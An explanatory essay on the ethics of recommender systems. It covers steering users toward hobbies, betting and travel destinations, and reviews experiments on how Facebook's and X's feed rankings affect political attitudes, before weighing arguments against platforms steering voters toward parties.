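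The user's interests are the same in both cases. But by the model's probabilities, someone looking for their favourite topic needs on average about 1.5 suggestions to find it when the specialist pays more, and about 4 when the general site does. The example is artificial, and a real user might give up before the fourth suggestion, which would limit what the platform could gain. Still, if a platform claims to promote climbing for people's health, an easy check is whether it promotes walking at least as much, even though walkers buy little equipment.

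Steering can also reduce variety across a whole population while increasing it for each person. Holtz and colleagues give an example in which four users each consume a different item (A, B, C or D), and a recommender then leads all four to consume A and B. Each user now has two interests instead of one, but nobody likes C or D any more. A platform that turned cooks, chess players and birdwatchers into climbers could have the same effect, and a small chess club might close for lack of members.

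Spotify's suggestions instead narrowed what each person listened to and made listeners less alike. Holtz and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which recommendations maintained or increased individual variety but reduced overall variety. They think the results may differ because of the algorithms, the settings and the ways of measuring variety. A platform therefore can't assume that broadening each person's feed will keep the overall range of hobbies wide. It would have to measure both individual and overall variety, and it could avoid much of the problem by suggesting different hobbies to different people.

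Climbing carries some risk of injury, too. Milano and colleagues point out that exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if no harm follows, just as a negligent doctor wrongs a patient who happens to recover. An ordinary beginner's video hardly wrongs its viewers, because they know that climbers can fall. A feed that favours videos of climbs without ropes because they hold attention is harder to defend, especially if it shows them to beginners who can't judge the danger.

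These objections rule out persistently steering the cook toward a target, particularly one that somebody has paid for, but they don't rule out a few suggestions that the cook can easily ignore.

### Betting instead of climbing

Betting on football, like climbing, takes money and free time and carries a risk, and many people enjoy it without coming to harm. But the case for suggesting climbing depends on the cook being able to stop, and some gamblers find stopping very hard. A loss can tempt them to bet more to win the money back. Partners and children who depend on the same household budget share the losses. The bookmaker earns money from what its customers lose, so it may be willing to pay the platform most to find the customers who suffer most.

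Small steps help a climber because each one teaches something that makes the next safer, but they may also lead a football fan to accept a betting app that the fan would have refused at the start. The fan's feed might move from match highlights to predictions, then to a free prediction game, then to clips of people celebrating their winnings, and finally to the app. Because each step resembles the previous one, the fan never reaches a point where refusal is likely.

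The impressionability score adds to the problem, because a system that steers the most easily influenced people most directly toward its target comes close to exploiting a weakness. With betting, those people may include some of the ones least able to stop. Zhu and colleagues found that using the personal score raised the share of film paths that reached the target from 23.2% to 25.9%, and the share of music paths from 11.8% to 14.2%. These gains are simulated, but they give a company a reason to estimate how easily it can influence each user.

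A platform could also steer people away from betting. When someone shows signs of a gambling problem, the charge of paternalism is weaker than it was for the cook, because many people with such a problem want to stop. But to detect the problem, the platform would have to draw intimate conclusions from the person's behavior.

Letting users block betting posts themselves seems more respectful. But Milano and colleagues criticise such tools in general for shifting responsibility onto users and best protecting those who know most about the technology. A filter can also reveal sensitive information, because someone who blocks betting posts is telling the platform that betting may be a problem for them.

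A simpler rule is to recommend betting only to adults who have asked for it. This requires no guesses about anyone's weaknesses, and people who enjoy a bet can still search for one. Some people who would have enjoyed betting will never get the suggestion, but most adults already know that betting exists, and missing a suggestion does little harm compared with being unable to stop.

Many hobbies fall between harmless and addictive. Sailing is not usually addictive, but it can be ruinously expensive. A feed that shows someone months of sunsets at sea before mentioning mooring fees makes them want to sail before they know what it costs. Showing the costs early would let people drop the idea while that is still easy.

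### Who else pays for a holiday

A holiday affects many more people than the cook's hobby does. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) user*, classify the people and organisations that a recommender affects. Besides users and the platform, these include the providers of the items, people "downstream" who are affected by users' choices, and third parties who never deal with the system but have an interest in how it works. For a holiday, hotels are providers, the traveller's children are downstream, and residents who can't sleep because of noisy tourists are third parties.

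Burke and colleagues write that research on recommenders has almost exclusively evaluated users' experience. Milano and colleagues found the same focus on users in work on ethics. Pappalardo and colleagues do count some wider effects, including higher carbon dioxide emissions, and treat congestion as an extreme case of the concentration that recommenders can cause. A travel feed can cause congestion even when it suits every user perfectly, because the same city may suit most of them in the same week.

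A platform can reduce the crowding by re-ranking its list. Suppose 10,000 people are planning a weekend away, and each goes to whichever of two cities the platform lists first. The platform predicts how much each person would enjoy each city on a ten-point scale. People's preferences are spread evenly across a range, from enjoying the lesser-known city 1 point more to enjoying the famous one 4 points more. The platform then adds a bonus to the lesser-known city's score.

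| Bonus for the lesser-known city | Visitors to the famous city | Visitors to the lesser-known city | Enjoyment lost, in points | Average loss per diverted traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 1.5 |

A small bonus reduces enjoyment only slightly because it mostly diverts people who hardly mind which city they visit. Doubling the bonus diverts twice as many people but reduces enjoyment four times as much, since it also diverts people with a clear preference. The table may overstate this loss, because the famous city becomes more pleasant for those who still go there. It certainly overstates the effect on crowds, because real travellers don't all choose the first item on a list.

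The consequences for everyone else are harder to classify as good or bad. With a bonus of 1, the famous city has 2,000 fewer visitors. If each would have spent €300, its businesses lose €600,000 that weekend, and some waiters lose their shifts. Businesses in the other city gain the same amount if the visitors spend as much there. But that city now has twice as many visitors, and its tenants may suffer if landlords start letting flats to tourists.

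Spreading visitors can also conflict with cutting emissions. If each traveller would cause 30 kg of carbon dioxide by taking the train to the famous city and 200 kg by flying to the lesser-known one, the 2,000 diversions add 340 tonnes. If the famous city were the one reached by plane, they would save 340 tonnes. A platform that sets the bonus is therefore trading off residents' peace, workers' incomes and the climate, even if nobody there thought of it that way.

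Steering travellers away from crowded cities isn't paternalistic, because the platform does it for the benefit of others. That can be an adequate reason. No one's wish to see a famous square is important enough that listing the city slightly lower would wrong them, and they can still search for it by name. The reason is weaker if the app hides the city altogether, or if reducing crowding also favours the hotels that pay the highest commission.

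### Telling travellers why a city comes first

Legal duties to disclose this kind of steering vary between countries, but the moral case for disclosure is strong. Burke and colleagues point to labels such as "Recommended for you", which suggest that only the user's interests count. They write that platforms routinely take other interests into account but are often reluctant to discuss them. A traveller who sees that label will reasonably assume that the app lists a city first because it expects them to enjoy it most. If the app has raised that city's score to reduce crowding in another, the assumption is false, and the steering depends on the traveller believing it.

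Burke and colleagues cite Spotify as a rare case of openness. The company says at the bottom of its page about recommendations that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may in some cases influence what it recommends. But a general notice on a separate page doesn't help anyone choose between two cities. It would help to put the reason beside the listing, such as "ranked higher because it is less crowded" or "ranked higher because this hotel pays us more".

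A platform might reply that travellers would ignore steering if they knew about it. *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Mondragón Briseño (2024), simulated readers using a book recommender. Their preferences changed by 2.58% when the system gave no books priority, by 9.79% when it secretly gave some books priority, and by 4.01% when the readers knew it was doing so. Disclosure therefore removed about four fifths of the extra change. This result depends on how the simulated readers respond to disclosure, so we can't use it to predict what travellers would do. The television experiment offers some evidence from real people. Viewers who heard that a prediction was tentative followed it less, but they had learned about the system's reliability, not its purpose.

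If disclosure weakens the steering, it should mainly prevent the diversions that would reduce travellers' enjoyment the most. In the example of the two cities, someone who would enjoy the famous one only 0.3 points more may be happy to go elsewhere on learning that the other city is quieter. Someone who would enjoy the famous one 2 points more will probably insist on it. A platform that discloses its reason can therefore keep many of the diversions that reduce enjoyment only slightly. However, residents of the lesser-known city gain nothing from a notice to travellers, and may want a say in whether the app sends visitors there at all.

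## Whether feeds change political views

A feed can affect a person's politics in several ways, and one effect can occur without the others. It affects which political posts the person sees (exposure). It may also affect their opinions on policies and current events, their dislike of people on the other political side (affective polarization), or the party they identify with. A voter with weak party ties might see more posts from party A and ignore them, or come to agree with party A about immigration and still vote for party B.

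### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to test the effects of its ranking. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranked feeds to chronological ones and studied them for three months.

These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on issue polarization (how far apart people are on policy), affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

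Related experiments on Meta's platforms also found no change in political attitudes. One showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, and another showed them fewer reshared posts, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andrew Guess.

The chronological feed changed so many things at once that some effects may have cancelled out. Seeing more untrustworthy content could have moved people's views one way, while seeing less incivility and spending less time online could have moved them another.

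Meta also changed its ranking after the election, using temporary emergency measures to reduce the spread of misinformation about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Guess and colleagues did not account for these measures. If the measures were in force during part of the study, the people who kept the ranked feed used an unusual version of it during that time.

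This criticism applies most directly to the finding that people saw more untrustworthy content with a chronological feed, because Facebook's usual ranking might have shown them just as much. It matters less for the finding on attitudes, which still holds for the feeds people had at the time. But the criticism also makes it harder to conclude that Facebook's ranking has no political effect in ordinary months.

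The people in the chronological group had also used a ranked feed before the study began, so the experiment could test the effect of removing the ranking but not the effect of first introducing it.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching from X's chronological feed to its ranked one, and the reverse. Users could choose either feed in 2023, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without X's cooperation. 76% of participants were already using the ranked feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one.

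The polling company YouGov recruited active users in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to that feed and completing a second survey, on average seven weeks later. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed that survey. Of these, 46% called themselves Democrats, 32% independents and 21% Republicans.

The design amounts to two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed.

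| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities matching Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
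| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Republicans' priorities included inflation, immigration and crime. All four differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, but none of the differences between the last two columns are.

Testing many outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If the index follows a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group that kept the chronological feed to about its 55th percentile. Switching the ranking off changed the index by only 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. That comparison had three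 times as many people, so a reversal as large as the original shift should have been easy to detect.

The change in opinions did not extend to party attachment. Gauthier and colleagues combined self-reported partisanship and affective polarization into one measure, and switching the ranking on changed it by −0.004 standard deviations. They suggest that such attachments may be too rigid to change over a short period. They did not measure votes, so the 5.5-point change in opinions on the Trump investigations can't be converted into a number of votes.

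The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. On the Trump investigations, the effect was concentrated among his more loyal supporters, which suggests the feed strengthened existing support more than it won over opponents. Independents are probably the closest group to voters with weak party ties, but the sample is too small for reliable comparisons between groups, and the main comparison by party combines independents with Republicans.

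This is evidence of influence as Carroll and colleagues define it, with the chronological feed as the baseline. But the evidence has limits. About a fifth of the participants dropped out between the surveys, although the researchers' checks suggest this did not produce the results. Some people did not keep to their assigned feed. About 85% said they used it always or most of the time, and a browser extension confirmed this for 89% of a smaller group. The participants were also active users, and Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects on people who rarely open the app.

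### Accounts that stay followed

To see how the two feeds differed, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each. Hundreds did, giving the researchers about 268,000 posts from each feed.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
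| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The researchers used a language model, Llama 3, to classify the posts and checked its classifications against human judgments. The ranked feed contained almost twice as much liberal content as conservative content, as expected in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. But compared with the chronological feed, the ranking increased conservative content more than liberal content and cut posts from news organisations by more than half.

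Conservative posts made up a larger share of political content in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed for both groups of users. Among Democrats, the share was 9.3% in the ranked feed and 5.4% in the chronological feed. Among Republicans and independents, it was 54.2% and 52.4%. The proportional increase was much larger for Democrats, yet their views barely changed, so seeing more posts from the other side evidently does not always persuade people.

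Switching the ranking on also changed whom people followed. The researchers collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among participants who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Conservatives accounted for the whole increase in political activists followed. Switching the ranking off did not significantly change the types of accounts people followed.

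Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why the effect ran in only one direction. Suppose the ranked feed shows a voter a post by an activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she later switches to the chronological feed, it will still include everything he posts, because she follows him.

The researchers could measure this because the extension also recorded the feed that people weren't using. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. On X, at least, a chronological baseline therefore contains some of the ranking's earlier influence.

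This explanation has gaps because no one in the experiment switched the ranking on and then off again, so the claim that the effects last depends on comparing different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college degree and more often used X for news. The researchers got much the same results when they adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that the groups may also differ in ways they did not measure, such as a desire for control.

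Many people with the chronological feed had probably used the ranked feed before, since it is the default. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect of returning to the ranked feed after a break rather than using it for the first time.

Opinions might also persist without reinforcement from followed accounts. The researchers found that only about one in ten people who started with the ranked feed followed a conservative account. Someone who decides that the investigations into Trump are unfair may still think so after the posts that persuaded them have disappeared.

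Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some support for the followed-accounts explanation, because leaving cuts off those accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, deactivation during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. If opinions simply persisted, leaving should have changed little. But people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' messages and gain free time, so these results can't isolate the effect of followed accounts.

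A clearer test would switch chronological users to the ranked feed for seven weeks, then switch half of them back. Researchers could ask some of those switched back to unfollow the accounts they had added. If opinions moved back only among those who unfollowed the accounts, those accounts would be the likely cause.

### Hostile posts and dislike of the other side

Other researchers have changed the ranking itself instead of switching it on or off. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment that used a browser extension to reorder X's ranked feed. In one version, which 727 people completed, the extension moved down posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. In the other, which 529 people completed, it moved those posts up.

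Such posts made up about 11% of the feed on average, or about 17 of the 158 posts that the average participant saw each day. Changing where these posts appeared in the feed was enough to change participants' affective polarization.

The participants answered short questions in the feed about their feelings and took a survey the day after the experiment ended. The results therefore can't show whether the effect lasts longer than a few days.

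This need not conflict with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's ranking had no detectable effect on affective polarization over seven weeks, because the experiments compared different feeds. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of post, chosen for its hostility. Gauthier and colleagues compared two whole feeds, both of which may contain plenty of hostile posts. A platform might therefore be able to make its users like the other side more or less, even if switching between its two existing feeds makes little difference.

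Engagement ranking can favour hostile posts even when users don't want them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 active X users in the United States in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (August 2026). They matched the sample to quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and used a browser extension to collect each person's ranked and chronological feeds in September and October 2024. They also asked participants about 19 personal values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and compared the answers with the values expressed in the posts.

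Posts from the accounts people followed tended to reflect their stated values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify the ones that conflicted with those values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes Epstein and colleagues' proposed explanation. People mostly liked and reposted content that suited their values, but they often replied to content that offended them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet they seem to have influenced the algorithm a great deal. The pattern was stronger for Democrats, and Ziv Epstein said more research was needed to find out why.

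X's 2023 code gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5, so a rare reaction can matter a lot. Suppose the predictions match what people do, and 1,000 interactions consist of 68 replies and 932 likes. The replies then contribute 918 points and the likes 466, so replies supply about two thirds of the score despite being less than 7% of the interactions.

The study found that people's likes and reposts mostly went to content they agreed with, and that conflict with their values appeared mainly in their replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account of the study, claims that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which doesn't fit the finding on likes and reposts.

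The study was observational, and it measured what appeared in people's feeds, not whether their views changed. A Democrat may argue with conservative posts without changing any opinions. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest this may be common, since Democrats saw more conservative posts in the ranked feed and their views hardly changed.

Audits that use test accounts have the same limit, but more severely. Researchers can set up accounts that follow certain politicians, record what the platform shows them and compare the results. This is a good way to detect a tilt in the ranking, because the researchers control everything the accounts do. But a test account has no opinions to change, doesn't get bored or angry, and can't show how much of the recommended content a real person would skip. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of YouTube and Google Search that found little evidence of filter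 bubbles, and at least one of the YouTube studies used such automated accounts. Such findings indicate what people are likely to see, but not how they would respond.

One remedy for hostile feeds is to rank posts by what users say they want instead of by what they react to. Milli and colleagues (2025) tried this in an exploratory analysis in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They had found no earlier work that measured the social and political effects of such a ranking. They warn that it might not help, because people could still prefer divisive or hostile posts after thinking about it. For example, if someone sincerely wants to read attacks on the party they oppose, a feed based on their stated preferences will still show them those attacks.

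### Why the results differ

The best-known disagreement, between the results from Meta's platforms and those from X, is smaller than it looks. Guess and colleagues took people off a ranked feed on Meta's platforms and found no change in attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found the same when they took people off X's ranked feed. They found an effect only when they moved people onto the ranked feed, which the Meta experiment did not test. The Meta result therefore does not prove that ranking has no political effect.

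Switching the ranking on may not change opinions on Facebook as it did on X. Roughly half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, and X is known as a place people go for politics. On a platform that mostly shows family photographs, the ranking has less political content to promote or hide. A ranking that boosted posts from both sides might also leave the average opinion unchanged, even if it made each side more extreme.

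The length of the experiments can't explain the difference by itself. The study of Facebook and Instagram lasted three months and found no change in attitudes, while Gauthier and colleagues found one in seven weeks. But all of the experiments were short compared with the years people spend on a platform. A small effect might fade as people get used to a feed or build up as they follow more accounts, and none of the experiments lasted long enough to show which.

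The choice of questions probably matters more. During a presidential campaign, people hear about the candidates from many sources, so changing one feed may have little effect. Gauthier and colleagues asked about events in the news in summer 2023, such as the investigations into Trump. Opinions on recent events may be less settled than those on long-standing issues, and much less so than party loyalty. That would explain why the ranking shifted views about Zelensky but not partisanship.

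Results may also depend on the month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates what would happen if every user had a chronological feed. Engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but it rose in about a third of the months. Although the simulation covers engagement and not opinions, it is a reason to be cautious about a single seven-week experiment, particularly because platforms can change their ranking at any time without telling researchers.

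Feeds may affect factual beliefs differently from opinions. Someone can come to see crime as the most important issue without believing anything false about it. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined surveys with records of online activity in two large panel studies, one about the 2020 election and the other about the COVID-19 pandemic. It found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not linked to a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Garrett studied how much people used the platforms, not how the platforms ranked posts, so he could have missed a harmful effect of ranking if other parts of the service offset it. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that feeds change opinions mainly by making people believe falsehoods.

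### Effects on what people post

All these experiments compare people who see different selections from the same stock of posts. If ranking also changes what people write, both groups see the changed posts, so comparing the groups won't measure that effect.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also affects what people post. Ranking gives some messages more attention, and people who post learn from experience which messages spread. Over time, this changes the information available to everyone, including people who don't use the ranked feed. Clementson thinks this explains how ranking can pose serious risks to public debate even if results on short-term persuasion are weak or mixed.

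An experiment could miss much of ranking's effect on a feed, because ranking also changes what politicians post. In an invented example, 10% of posts attack a political party before a platform introduces ranking. Politicians then notice that their attacks reach more people than their policy proposals, and after a few years the share rises to 30%. Researchers now randomly assign users to a chronological feed, where 30% of posts are attacks, or a ranked feed, where 35% are.

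| Comparison | Attacks in the ranked feed | Attacks in the alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chronological feed today | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| With the platform before it introduced ranking | 35% | 10% | 25 points |

The experiment correctly estimates the effect of switching one user to a chronological feed, but that user avoids only a small part of ranking's effect. Ending ranking across the whole platform might have a much larger effect than the experiment found, because politicians would then have less reason to write attacks.

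Clementson's article is a commentary, so it can't establish how large this effect is. The argument is plausible because many people who post for a living closely track how their posts perform, as the published guides to X's ranking weights suggest. But politicians attacked one another long before social media, and a rise in hostile posts after a platform introduces ranking could have other causes, such as a bitter election. Ranking could also improve what people post if it rewarded accurate or considerate posts.

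Testing the idea would require changing how posters are rewarded, as well as what readers see in their feeds. A platform could stop ranking by engagement in some countries or language communities and compare what people there write over the following year with what people write elsewhere. It could also randomly vary how much extra reach creators get for posts that draw angry replies, and record whether their next posts become angrier. Outside researchers can't run either experiment without the platform's help, because a browser extension changes only what its user sees, not what other people write.

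### What the results say about intent

Even a clear political effect is weak evidence that anyone at the platform wanted it. Posts in X's ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A ranking based only on engagement could have favoured conservative activists because their posts drew more reactions, making the political shift a side effect. But the data could look the same if the training had rewarded the shift or an owner had secretly added points to conservative posts.

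The dates don't settle the question either. The experiment took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, but about a year before he publicly endorsed Trump. Huszár and colleagues found that in 2020, when the company had different owners, its ranking already favoured the mainstream right in most of the countries they studied. This makes it less likely that Musk's purchase created the tilt, but somebody could still have strengthened it later, or noticed it and chosen to leave it alone.

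Auditors with access to the system's internals could find better evidence of intent. They could compare conservative and liberal posts for which the system predicts the same reactions from the same user. If the feed still ranked the conservative posts higher, something other than predicted engagement would be the cause, and the auditors could look for a rule or setting that explained it. If it ranked them equally, a deliberate bonus in the final score would be unlikely, but the auditors would still have to check whether the predictions were biased.

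Statements by employees can at least also show what a company knew. After the study by Epstein and colleagues appeared, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies. According to 404 Media, he wrote that the company had known that angry replies were causing people to see more such content. He added that a change made the month before, which gave much more weight to predicted replies on friends' posts, had reduced this effect by an order of magnitude. No independent measurement confirms that figure. His statement concerns posts that make people angry, not posts that favour a party, so it doesn't show whether anyone at X knew that the feed was moving opinions in a conservative direction.

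## Whether a feed should steer users toward or away from political parties

Suppose a platform ranks posts that favour party A higher, and this leads some voters with weak party ties to support the party. They are happy with the change. If the platform had led them to love climbing in the same way, their satisfaction would help justify the steering. Many people think it does much less to justify steering that benefits a party, mainly because steering votes threatens equality among citizens as well as the interests of the steered voter.

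### The argument from political equality

The argument has four premises:

1. Citizens should form political judgements as equals, so nobody is entitled to decide for others which party deserves their support.
2. An operator that steers its feed toward a party is trying to decide this for its users.
3. One operator reaches millions of voters, who have no comparable influence over the operator or over one another.
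4. A voter's later approval cannot entitle the operator to this power.

If all four are true, steering toward a party is wrong even when the voter ends up grateful.

Lazar, who wrote with Benn on automated influence, defends something close to the first premise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*. He writes that people who put themselves in a position to judge what is good or bad for others place themselves above them. He counts this in favour of chronological feeds, which order posts without judging their content, but he rejects such feeds on other grounds and wants platforms to rank posts by better standards. The premise therefore can't forbid every judgement about content. It is more plausible as a claim about choosing a party, because elections exist to settle that choice by counting each citizen's judgement once.

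The second premise covers only intentional steering. A ranking that helps party A as a side effect may need correcting, but its operator hasn't tried to choose for anyone.

Invented numbers illustrate the third premise. A volunteer who talks to 200 voters and wins over 2% of them gains four votes for her party. A feed that reaches 10 million voters and wins over 0.1% of them gains 10,000, the same as 2,500 such volunteers. Nobody has measured an effect of that size on votes, and the experiment on X found changes in opinions but not in party attachment. If feeds can't change votes at all, the third premise is much weaker. *Epistemic Injustice and the Attention Economy* argues that people who don't get the attention they are due lose some of their ability to influence what others believe. A feed that hides party B's supporters does this to them even if it never changes a vote, so they, like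 the feed's readers, have a reason to complain.

There are two reasons to accept the fourth premise. First, the steering may itself have produced the voter's approval, and Lazar warns against relying heavily on users' preferences for this reason. Second, the steering affects people other than the voter. Lazar argues that the consent people give by joining a platform does little to justify harm to those who never consented. The same applies to approval after the fact, since one voter's gratitude doesn't compensate party B's supporters who never used the platform.

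A defender of steering can reply that all political persuasion affects people who didn't agree to it. When the volunteer wins four votes, party B's supporters lose ground too, and nobody thinks she needed their permission. This is correct, and shows that the fourth premise depends on the third. Persuasion needs special permission when the persuader has a power that other citizens can't match or answer, which the volunteer, as one citizen among many, doesn't have.

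### Newspapers, speech rights and dangerous parties

Few people think a newspaper wrongs its readers by endorsing a party, but those readers can see the endorsement, know who wrote it and buy another paper. When a feed steers users away from a party, the operator expresses its opinion by selecting other people's posts. Users see posts by friends and politicians, and may conclude that hardly anyone is enthusiastic about that party. Leaving is also harder than switching newspapers because, as Lazar points out, someone who quits a platform with a critical mass of users loses access to the network.

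These differences are matters of degree. A region's only newspaper has some of the same power, and a small social network that openly supports a party has little of it. The argument is therefore mainly about hidden or concentrated power, not partisanship itself.

Platforms can also claim that their ranking is their own speech. Lazar accepts that they should have more freedom here than governments, because a government can take away a speaker's liberty or property, while a platform can only take away an audience. But he argues that someone who governs how other people communicate can't treat the rules as mere self-expression in which the state has no say. Even if courts find that the law protects partisan ranking, the moral objection remains, since people have a legal right to do many things they shouldn't do.

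The hardest objection concerns parties that threaten democracy. If a party promises to take the vote away from a minority, anyone who cares about political equality has a reason to want it to lose. Steering voters away from that party might protect the equality that the argument relies on.

Supporters of many parties sincerely see their main rival as a threat to democracy. If an operator is allowed to steer users whenever it shares this fear, it could do so in any tense election. It would be safer to set rules about conduct, such as bans on threatening election workers or spreading false polling dates, and apply them to everyone. A party that breaks the rules more often would lose more reach because of its conduct rather than its positions.

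Such rules wouldn't stop a polite party whose manifesto proposes to abolish elections. An operator could make sure that voters see accurate reports of the manifesto, which leaves the judgement to them. In some emergencies, that may not be enough. Lazar allows that when institutions fail, a private company can have temporary authority because it is competent and nobody better is available. This exception would be easy to abuse, so an operator that relies on it should at least say publicly what it is doing and when it will stop.

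Treating all posts alike can also favour a government that has silenced its opponents. If the opposition's leaders are in prison and can't post, the feed will mostly show the government's posts. Promoting the few remaining opposition posts would partly restore equality between the parties.

### A feed that openly takes a side

Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, asks what different theories of democracy imply for software that selects news. In the liberal theories she describes, groups compete for support in a marketplace of ideas, and citizens mainly need enough information to vote. A recommender built on this view can give the most popular opinions the most prominence. It doesn't have to represent opinions equally, and no speaker has a right to an audience.

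That allows a service to support party A openly, provided that others compete with it. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) likewise ties the kind of diversity a media organisation should offer to its editorial mission, so a party newspaper and a public broadcaster could reasonably rank the same stories differently. An openly partisan service is also honest, and readers who know about its slant can discount it, which they can't do with a feed that falsely claims to be neutral.

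Another defence comes from agonism, a theory that treats political conflict as permanent and tries to make it productive. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that research on news recommenders has wrongly neglected agonism in favour of liberal and deliberative theories. On an agonistic view, several openly partisan feeds might serve a country better than a single feed that plays down political disagreement.

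But Helberger's liberal recommender must not intentionally exclude any opinion or manipulate people's political choices, and it should be independent of outside interests such as political parties. She also considers concentrated power over opinion, such as that of social media platforms, a serious threat to liberal democracy. Open partisanship is therefore easiest to defend for small services that people choose because of their politics. On a platform that half the country uses to keep in touch with friends, announcing the slant would warn users but would not help party B.

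### What equal treatment could mean

A large platform might instead promise to treat the parties equally, but it would have to say in what respect. Suppose party A won 60% of the vote at the last election and party B won 40%. The feed has room for 100 party posts per user. Party A's supporters react to 4% of their party's posts, party B's supporters react to 9% of theirs, and nobody reacts to the other side's posts.

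If the audience matches the electorate, 100 viewers react an average of 2.4 times to a post from party A (60 × 4%) and 3.6 times to a post from party B (40 × 9%). The platform could show the same number of posts from each party, or divide the posts in proportion to votes or to these averages.

| Rule | Posts from A | Posts from B | Posts per 1% of the vote | Posts per reaction per 100 viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
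| Equal exposure | 50 | 50 | A 0.83, B 1.25 | A 20.8, B 13.9 |
| In proportion to votes | 60 | 40 | A 1.00, B 1.00 | A 25.0, B 11.1 |
| Equal response to equal engagement | 40 | 60 | A 0.67, B 1.50 | A 16.7, B 16.7 |

Each rule treats the parties equally by one measure and unequally by the others. The last rule even puts the parties in the opposite order from the election result, because the smaller party's supporters react so much more often. All three rules agree only if the parties have equal votes and draw equal reactions.

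Giving every party equal exposure lets voters compare them, and works reasonably well when there are two. With ten, a party that won 0.5% of the vote would get a tenth of the posts, and a large party could nearly double its share by splitting in two. Allocating posts by vote share avoids both problems and respects what voters chose at the last election. But it also protects the winners and gives nothing to a party founded since then.

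The third rule, responding equally to equal engagement, doesn't require party labels and lets new parties rise quickly. But a party can improve its position by making people angry, as X's experience with replies suggests. Lazar proposes a standard adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people's chances of getting a job should depend on their talent and effort, not on morally irrelevant factors. If chances to reach an audience should work the same way, a party can fairly earn more attention with better posts. The third rule meets this standard only if reactions are a fair sign of quality, and they often aren't.

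The theories of democracy that Helberger describes have different implications for what a recommender should show. Ranking by popularity is acceptable under the liberal theory. Under participatory theories, citizens should take an active part in politics, and inclusiveness and equality matter more than proportionality. A recommender based on these theories would represent all significant interests in society and, in some versions, give marginalised groups extra space. Under deliberative theories, people should form their views by comparing them with other people's reasons, so a recommender would show readers ideas that challenge their beliefs.

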